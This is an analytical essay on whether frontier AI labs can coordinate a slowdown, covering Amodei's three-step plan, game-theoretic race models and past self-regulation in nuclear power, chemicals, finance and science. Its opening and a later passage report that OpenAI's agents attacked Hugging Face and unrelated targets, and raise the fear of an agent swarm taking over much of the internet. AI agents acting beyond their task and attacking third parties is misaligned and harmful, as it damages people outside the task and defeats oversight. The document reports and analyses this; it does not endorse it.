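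A more practical proposal came from Anthropic. On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had, in his view, behaved at Hugging Face like a fanatically devoted collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

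Amodei had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 could do little to deceive people or carry out attacks. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models, however, can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. The benefit depends on labs spending that time on safety, which a limit on capabilities alone would not make them do.

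The plan has three steps, which do not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each lab hosts embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, paying close attention to whether anyone can verify compliance.

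A lab has little reason to slow down if it cannot see whether its rivals are slowing down too. A lab that secretly carried on would gain ground on those that kept their word, so an alliance to slow down is the easiest kind to break.

Several rivals supported the call, including Hassabis. Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would host embedded evaluators too, a commitment that people can check. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which does not commit xAI to anything. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Huang, whose company sells chips to most of the industry, called the warnings "irresponsible".

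Altman went further on 23 September, when he told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Six days later, at its developer conference, the company launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. This did not necessarily break his promise, because OpenAI could launch products while training new models more slowly. But without an agreed measure of speed, nobody could say what would count as breaking it.

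Progress on the three steps has been uneven. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for committing to the first step, but he thinks practical difficulties have somewhat weakened the promise. Protecting the labs' intellectual property makes full employee-like access expensive and annoying to provide. On the second step, the White House accord commits companies to audits but doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI. More than a thousand lab employees had already asked the government to help develop the tools for such limits. On the third step, Amodei has welcomed an American plan for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could prevent a misunderstanding, but it would not end the race between the two countries.

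In November, Amodei published a sequel with principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

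## Why informal agreements between competitors break down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if they all slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. If labs faced that choice only once, they would all race. Because they face it repeatedly, each can threaten to race if another breaks the agreement. Whether the threat works depends on how much a lab gains by breaking its word, how soon the others notice and how long the contest lasts.

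### A game between two labs

Suppose two equally strong labs agree to slow down. Each quarter, each lab either restrains itself or races. Each earns R if both restrain themselves and P if both race. P is lower than R because racing is expensive and dangerous. A lab that defects, by racing while the other restrains itself, earns T, the highest payoff. To discourage this, each lab threatens to race forever once it catches the other defecting.

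Let d be the weight a lab gives to next quarter's earnings compared with this quarter's. It depends on how patient the lab is and on the chance that the contest continues. If patience alone would lead a lab to value next quarter's earnings at 98% of this quarter's, and there is a 90% chance that nobody will have won by then, d is 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.88.

A lab that never defects earns R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). If the other lab takes k quarters to notice a defection, the defector earns T for k quarters and P from then on. That adds up to [T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ]/(1 − d). The denominators are the same, so restraint pays at least as well as defection when:

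R ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ

Rearranging gives:

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what a defector gains each quarter before the other lab notices, and the denominator is how far its earnings fall afterwards. With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, the ratio is 4/8, or 0.5. If the other lab notices after one quarter, d must be at least 0.5, which most companies would easily satisfy. If the other lab takes three quarters to notice, d³ must be at least 0.5, so d must be at least 0.79.

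Even then, restraint is not guaranteed. If each lab expects the other to race, both will race, because neither gains by holding back alone.

### What makes restraint harder

Secret training runs increase k. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, points out that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos. With the payoffs above, a lab whose d is 0.88 will keep the agreement if its rival would notice a defection within five quarters, but not if the rival would need six. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing tends to promote secrecy, so an agreement that is starting to fail also becomes harder to monitor.

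The punishment for defecting is weaker if the defector gains a decisive lead. The formula assumes that the labs return to an even race, worth 2 a quarter, once the other lab notices. If the defector instead keeps a lead worth 5 a quarter, the right-hand side rises to 4/5, and with k = 3 a lab needs a d of at least 0.93 to keep its word. If the lead is worth more than 6, no amount of patience is enough to prevent defection, because the defector is better off even after discovery than if it had kept its word.

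d is lower when the race is nearly over. If the chance that the contest continues falls from 90% to 75% a quarter, d falls to about 0.74, and the labs have to notice a defection within two quarters instead of five. If everyone knows which quarter will be the last, the agreement fails from the start. Nobody can punish a defection in the last quarter, so both labs will race then. Neither lab then has anything to lose by defecting in the quarter before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter.

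Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play only once. Amodei wants a slowdown mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, but that is therefore also a reason to expect an informal slowdown to fail.

Real agreements are also vaguer than the game. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping its promises. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had not submitted Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. *AI Round-Up* (2026), by the London law firm Fladgate, calls this a first for a major model and a notable break from two years of common practice. Rivals could reasonably have seen it as a defection or not, because the practice was voluntary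 and no text defined a breach.

This makes it risky for each lab to threaten to race forever if the other defects. Suppose that each quarter brings a 5% chance that one lab wrongly concludes that the other has defected. The chance of at least one false alarm in three years is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, and one false alarm would end an agreement that both labs had kept. Labs could forgive a first offence, which Askell and colleagues think can be valuable, but forgiveness also reduces the penalty for defecting.

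### When labs would rather hold back together

The prisoner's dilemma may be too gloomy a description of the labs' situation. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, and Amodei agreed that he would prefer that. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) as a sign that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals did. Neither man risked anything by answering this way, but if they were sincere, the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting even when the others cooperate.

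In a stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers the stag but will settle for a hare if the others seem likely to leave. Labs would be in this position if each gained more from mutual restraint (R) than from racing while the others held back (T), perhaps because a lead isn't worth the extra danger of racing for it. They might still race because they fear that the others will.

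Suppose a lab's payoff is R if both it and its rival hold back, T if it races while its rival holds back, S if it holds back while its rival races, and P if both race. If p is the probability the lab assigns to its rival holding back, then holding back is at least as good as racing when pR + (1 − p)S is at least pT + (1 − p)P. If R = 6, T = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, this requires the lab to believe there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will hold back.

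Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, identified five changes that make cooperation more likely. One is greater trust, which raises p itself. The table uses the same illustrative payoffs to show how the other four would reduce the confidence a lab needs.

| Change | New payoff | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67% |
| Shared upside: joint restraint is worth more | R = 8 | 40% |
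| Low exposure: holding back alone costs less | S = 1 | 50% |
| Low advantage: racing alone gains less | T = 4 | 50% |
| Shared downside: open racing is worse for everyone | P = 1 | 50% |

To bring these changes about, they recommend correcting exaggerated beliefs about how much companies' interests conflict, and working together on safety research. They also suggest that labs open up gradually, each revealing a little and waiting for the others to do the same before going further, so that none has much to gain by defecting at any one step. They stress that companies can agree on safety and still compete on everything else. But close competition, like that between the leading American labs, makes all of this harder.

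Askell and colleagues note that repetition can itself turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. In the two-lab game, labs need much less trust in each other to cooperate if they can detect defection quickly. Suppose the payoffs are the original ones (T = 10, R = 6, P = 2), with S = 0 and d = 0.88, and each lab either races from the start or holds back until it detects the other racing. If detection takes one quarter, holding back is the better choice for a lab that sees at least a 7% chance of its rival holding back too. That threshold rises to 30% if detection takes three quarters, and to 81% if it takes five.

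### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), includes no agreements between teams. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

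A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the cut gains the team xse/μ on average. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster by x, an expected loss of x/n. Teams choose the safety level at which the gain and loss are equal, s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that value is above 1.

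The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to one case, with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What teams know | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to keep the result safe. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability affects the chance of winning much more than cutting corners does. Then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

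In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. However, if enmity is low and cutting corners brings a big advantage, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

This is compatible with the two-lab game, in which labs need to watch each other, because the two games involve different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues let teams see how capable their rivals are, in a game where each team chooses once and has no promise to keep. In the repeated two-lab game, a lab needs to know whether its rival is keeping an agreement. An embedded evaluator could confirm that a lab has not started a forbidden training run without revealing how good its latest model is. This is a reason to let labs keep some technical findings secret, as long as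 they don't also hide breaches.

### Newer models and an experiment

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and danger begins when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research. A disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is high, permanent racing is not stable, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by pausing briefly. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other, even though both would be better off keeping pace.

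In one example from this middle zone, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, but that is enough to make it race. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, partly because a firm that keeps pace with the research gives up less growth.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case in which firms can hide their progress until they release a model. In the middle zone, restraint then survives only if rivals learn of that progress after a short delay, since a firm that secretly speeds up can otherwise build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. His proposal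 might protect the public from some misuse, but it could also lengthen the delay, because rivals would know less about what each lab had.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh add trust to the model, with each firm suspecting that the other may never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes, and if it is high, they very probably stop. At intermediate levels, better monitoring can at first do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. Monitoring helps again once it is fast enough.

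*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the danger does not restrain competitors because a catastrophe would hurt each company just as much whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a company compares moving first with letting a rival do so. This argument is sound if the rival would build an equally dangerous system at about the same time, but it is much weaker if one lab's restraint would delay the danger or persuade the other to slow down.

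In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three labs during a takeoff, the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power may go to capability research, chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, the takeoff takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. If the labs kept racing but each spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance would still be 54%.

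When only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. Gan concludes that the White House accord won't slow the race, because each lab still has as much to gain from speed as before. The 75% and the 18 months are assumptions from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition in the model so that labs would race as fast as that scenario assumes, so the model can't be used to judge how dangerous the real race is. The comparison between a rule for one lab and a rule for all is a more useful result.

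People behave somewhat as these models predict. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played competing developers. They tended to copy their opponent's previous choice, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. Unsafe development always earns the player more within a round, but it raises the risk of losing everything at the end.

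Chief executives have more at stake and more advisers than the participants did. The risk in the game also falls only on the player who takes it, whereas a catastrophe would harm others too. Still, the result suggests that an agreement is most likely to fail at a lab that is behind, which has the least to protect by slowing down.

### Pledges that depend on what rivals do

A lab can try to avoid the risk of moving first by making its promise conditional. In its June statement, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and systems existed to verify it. It said it would help build those systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

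The pledge fits the stag hunt well, but if every lab made it, they could all keep racing without breaking their word, because each promised to slow down only if the others did. The phrase "at or near the frontier" is also vague enough to mean three companies or ten, so a lab that didn't want to slow down could nearly always point to one that hadn't. And a company's statement of what it expects to do is weaker than a promise to do it.

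Anthropic accepts that a credible pause needs agreement on what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges disputes. Labs could name the companies that have to join and have every promise take effect on the same day, once all have signed. No lab would then have to slow down first or alone. An outside evaluator could report breaches to everyone at once, though each lab would still have to trust the evaluator and decide what to do about a breach.

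In a report published the day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI argued that no single lab or company should determine the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. That may be right, but it also gave OpenAI a reason not to make a similar pledge. Altman's later promise to host embedded evaluators is worth more than a similar pledge would have been, because it commits OpenAI to giving up some secrecy before anyone else has slowed down.

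Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. Each would promise not to keep the other's data. A contract is easier to enforce than a pledge, but this one would cover only models already on sale, so neither company could use it to detect a secret training run.

### Labs outside the agreement

Labs that never joined an alliance can undermine it even if every member keeps its word. Members cannot deter these labs by threatening to race, because the labs are racing already. How long members can slow down without being overtaken depends on their lead and on how fast the outsiders are moving.

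Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders are eight months behind and continue at full speed while the members slow to half speed. The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so the outsiders catch up after 16 months. But outsiders often learn from the members by reading their research, stealing their models or distilling them (training a model on a stronger model's answers). If this means that the outsiders slow to 70% of full speed when the members slow down, they need 40 months to catch up. So a slowdown could last a long time without everyone's consent, if the members know how large their lead is.

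China is the outsider that American labs and officials mention most. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports export limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. These measures would give the members more time, but they also make Chinese labs less likely to join because they look like an attempt to hold China back. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". President Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

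Even if an alliance of American labs keeps its agreement to hold back a model, another developer could release an equally strong one with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap with the leading American ones. Once a company has released the weights, it cannot withdraw them, and nobody can monitor every copy.

Openness could in theory also help end the race. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its research added. Labs fall well short of this in practice. They publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they release. Gan's model also covers only the danger of losing control of AI, not the danger of criminals misusing a published model.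 If only the trailing labs publish, the leaders still have a lead to protect.

An agreement to slow down may even create new competitors outside it. Researchers who dislike the slowdown can leave and start a company, much as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI wanting more caution, and investors might well fund it. An alliance that covers only today's leading labs would need a way to admit new ones as they approach the frontier.

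### Whether labs already have reason to be careful

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues that labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, even without coordination. In the two-lab game, his argument implies that T is lower than it looks. A lab that rushes out a dangerous model may lose customers, staff and its reputation, and a serious accident could bring lawsuits and strict new laws. If these consequences are severe enough, each lab will restrain itself whatever its rivals do, and an agreement is unnecessary.

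This argument has some merit. Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. In AI, being first may not be worth much, since a later company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on similar forces. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also fits the argument, since it may have been partly commercial.

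However, the comparison with medicines supports Zuckerberg less than it seems to. Askell and colleagues think drug companies are careful largely because regulation, liability and market forces penalize them for safety failures. All three are weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and an accident may hurt people who never bought anything. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and they could have done so whether or not it was an OpenAI customer.

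A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $30 billion by rushing, but rushing adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the world $20 trillion. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the lab's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so rushing pays. The lab's directors might still refuse because they care about other people or want to stay alive, but that restraint would come from their values rather than from the market.

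Moreover, fear of accidents restrains only the people who feel it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismisses warnings of human extinction as unscientific, though he thinks labs that can't contain their experiments should shut down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees little danger always races, however frightened the others are. Rivals who know that an executive sees little danger will be less willing to slow down.

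The natural incentives were already in place before the break-ins of 2026, and they did not prevent them.

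## What self-regulation achieved in other dangerous fields

Nuclear utilities, chemical companies, stockbrokers and scientists have all tried to regulate themselves, usually after an accident or a scandal. The results range from one of the most respected inspection systems in any industry to a proposed pact that failed because one party refused. The cases differ in how many parties had to agree, whether all of them suffered when one had an accident, who inspected them, what a party could lose by cheating and whether a government backed the rules.

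### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Jimmy Carter recommended that the industry create its own safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). By the end of that year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the utilities believed another accident at any plant could ruin them all.

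INPO's standards for running a plant well go beyond what the law requires. Utilities help to draft them, but INPO decides, according to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who know where to look for problems. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, tough language and confidentiality among the reasons it works. Confidentiality makes plant staff more willing to talk, but it also prevents the public from seeing which plants did badly.

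According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, INPO holds a closed session every year where it shows the chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst. A low rank is embarrassing and can also be expensive. Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

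INPO has pushed harder when embarrassment failed. It had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 INPO's president sent the company a scathing assessment, which reached its directors. The company's chairman and its president soon left. Rees treats this as the moment when utilities learned that INPO could end careers, but a government order was keeping the plant closed at the time.

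The utilities also share liability under the federal Price-Anderson Act, which requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. Devanney's *Why is INPO far more effective* argues that this "suicide pact" made the industry act in 1979. But an owner could then owe at most $5 million per reactor, compared with roughly $160 million now, so fear of closure and of much stricter rules probably mattered more at the start.

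### Separating INPO's effect from the regulator's

American reactors run far better than they did in 1980. A typical plant then had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and since the late 1990s it has usually had fewer than one. Plants then produced less than 60% of their possible output, and they have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effect and credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

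Researchers can't easily tell how much of this INPO achieved, because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also rewrote many of its rules after Three Mile Island and stationed inspectors at the plants. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that this change, together with mergers among plant owners, raised the affected reactors' output by about 10%.

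Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

INPO probably added something of its own. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that its inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and a regulator has little reason to flatter a private body. But INPO's power to make a stubborn utility listen seems to have depended a good deal on the NRC. It is therefore worrying that Nieh has justified a plan for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, which the NRC itself helped to produce.

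A better test may come from the new reactor companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs. Of nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. If some newcomers build plants outside INPO, researchers will have a comparison group, although the companies that join may already be the more careful ones.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

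Researchers know much more about Responsible Care, the programme the Chemical Manufacturers Association created in October 1989, because most American chemical companies never joined it. The association was responding to a collapse in the industry's reputation, especially after the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Individual companies could do little about this because people did not distinguish between them.

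The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but set no targets. A company had to reduce waste continually, for example, but chose how much and of what kind, so it could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked. One of the association's directors described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". INPO, by contrast, had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

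King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that plants must file with the government. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

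The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the study is better evidence that the programme did no good than that it did harm. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so almost any member could show an impressive record even if the programme had contributed nothing.

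King and Lenox think a scheme without penalties attracts companies with something to hide. Membership creates a "smoke screen", because careless companies can claim the same membership as careful ones. They also point out that the members were protecting the industry's reputation rather than the air and water. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch need the fish to survive, but a trade association can protect a reputation with better publicity.

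Later studies had mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for the kind of firm that joins. They found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave only 0.66 per 100 plants, which would be about 15% from the same starting point, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

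One possible reason the programme reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so managers have a strong reason to use other companies' advice on preventing one. Cutting routine emissions mostly benefits the neighbours. If this is right, sharing good practice works without penalties when carelessness harms the company itself, but does much less when the harm falls on other people.

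### What outside certification added

King and Lenox had hoped that outside checks would help. The industry was already moving toward them, and told the Duke Chronicle that a new management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member had to have its system certified by a third party.

Two studies compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how bad they were. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions.

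Accidents are rare, so the first study could have missed a modest benefit, and members may already have made the easy improvements. But the most likely reason for the disappointing results is that the certifiers checked whether a company had a working management system and did not set a limit on its emissions. The audits promised under the White House accord have the same weakness.

The industry association, however, announces record employee safety among its members in BIC Magazine's *Responsible Care companies deliver third consecutive year*. That may well be true, but without figures for similar non-members, it is no more evidence that the program works than the falling emissions of the 1990s were.

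### FINRA and the stockbrokers

Stockbrokers had to join a self-regulatory association. After the crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, and in 1938 it allowed brokers to form associations that would regulate their members under SEC supervision. The main association merged with the New York Stock Exchange's enforcement arm in 2007 to become FINRA, the model for the AI standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed.

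Thomas (2026) argues for an AI version of FINRA in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. FINRA writes detailed rules, examines its 3,000-plus member firms and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. Those it punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. The SEC must approve major rules, which often takes a few months. Minor rules take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas thinks this speed would suit AI, where a test can be out of date before a legislature finishes discussing it.

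FINRA's record is mixed. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many popular shares. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor, which was responsible for policing these dealers, had not stopped them. The SEC then insisted that it add more public representatives to its board.

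Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme from inside a member firm of the securities industry's self-regulator. His sons reported him in 2008 after he confessed to them. The self-regulator had missed the fraud, and so had the SEC, which had examined his business several times. Government oversight of a self-regulator therefore doesn't guarantee that fraud will be caught.

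Because membership is compulsory, researchers also can't compare members with brokers outside FINRA, but they can study the members through its public records. In 2019 the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. FINRA can bar people from the industry, but it often leaves the decision to employers who want good salespeople.

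The rules now require its board to have more public members than industry representatives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that this may not be enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. It proposes using money from outside the industry to write AI safety standards and having labs pay for shared testing equipment.

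### Fission in 1939 and recombinant DNA in 1974

Scientists have also tried restraint with much less formal organization. In February 1939, weeks after news of nuclear fission broke, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. Szilard feared that fission might release enough neutrons to start a chain reaction and so make a bomb possible, and he wanted physicists to keep such results from Nazi Germany. Colleagues in the United States and Britain were willing to hold back, but in March Joliot-Curie's team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

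Szilard's friends tried again. Joliot-Curie replied in April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. His team then published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and the Americans published their own results. That same month, physicists in Germany alerted their government to the military possibilities. The proposal had no inspectors or penalties to enforce it, and physicists who kept quiet risked losing credit for a major discovery.

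Secrecy worked better once there was a war. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which asked authors to delay the sensitive ones. By then France had fallen, most of the physicists concerned were on the same side, and editors could have papers checked before publication. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared from the journals, concluded from this that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

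Biologists in the 1970s had an easier task. Researchers had learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, and nobody is known to have broken the pause. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have inserted genes from viruses, including ones that cause tumours in animals.

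The pause ended seven months later, in February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made these precautions conditions of its grants in 1976. No epidemic has come from genes spliced in a laboratory, and NIH later relaxed the rules. This is weak evidence that the pause prevented harm, since the experiments may never have been very dangerous.

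Berg asked for much less than Szilard. He named particular experiments, and everyone knew that a meeting would soon decide what came next. Scientists could carry on with other work and publish it. They also shared an interest in avoiding an accident, because frightened politicians might have restricted the whole field. Szilard wanted physicists in several countries to stay silent for as long as Germany was a threat, and one who refused would not have made trouble for the others' laboratories.

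### Which conditions AI labs meet

The table puts the four fields, with science split into its two attempts, beside the frontier labs as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Parties | Shared blame for one accident | Inspection | Price of cheating or staying out | State backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Every US nuclear utility | Strong | Teams with staff from other plants | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | NRC |
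| Responsible Care | 130 firms in 1990, 160 by 1996 | Strong after Bhopal | Self-assessment, then outside certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Ordinary environmental law |
| FINRA | More than 3,000 firms | Limited | FINRA's own examiners | Fines or loss of the right to trade | Compulsory by law, under the SEC |
| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories in several countries | None | None | None | None |
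| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small field, worldwide | Fairly strong | None | Reputation, and later grants | NIH, informally at first |
| Frontier labs | Five in the US, others in China and France | Partial | Auditors the labs choose | Mostly bad publicity | A voluntary accord |

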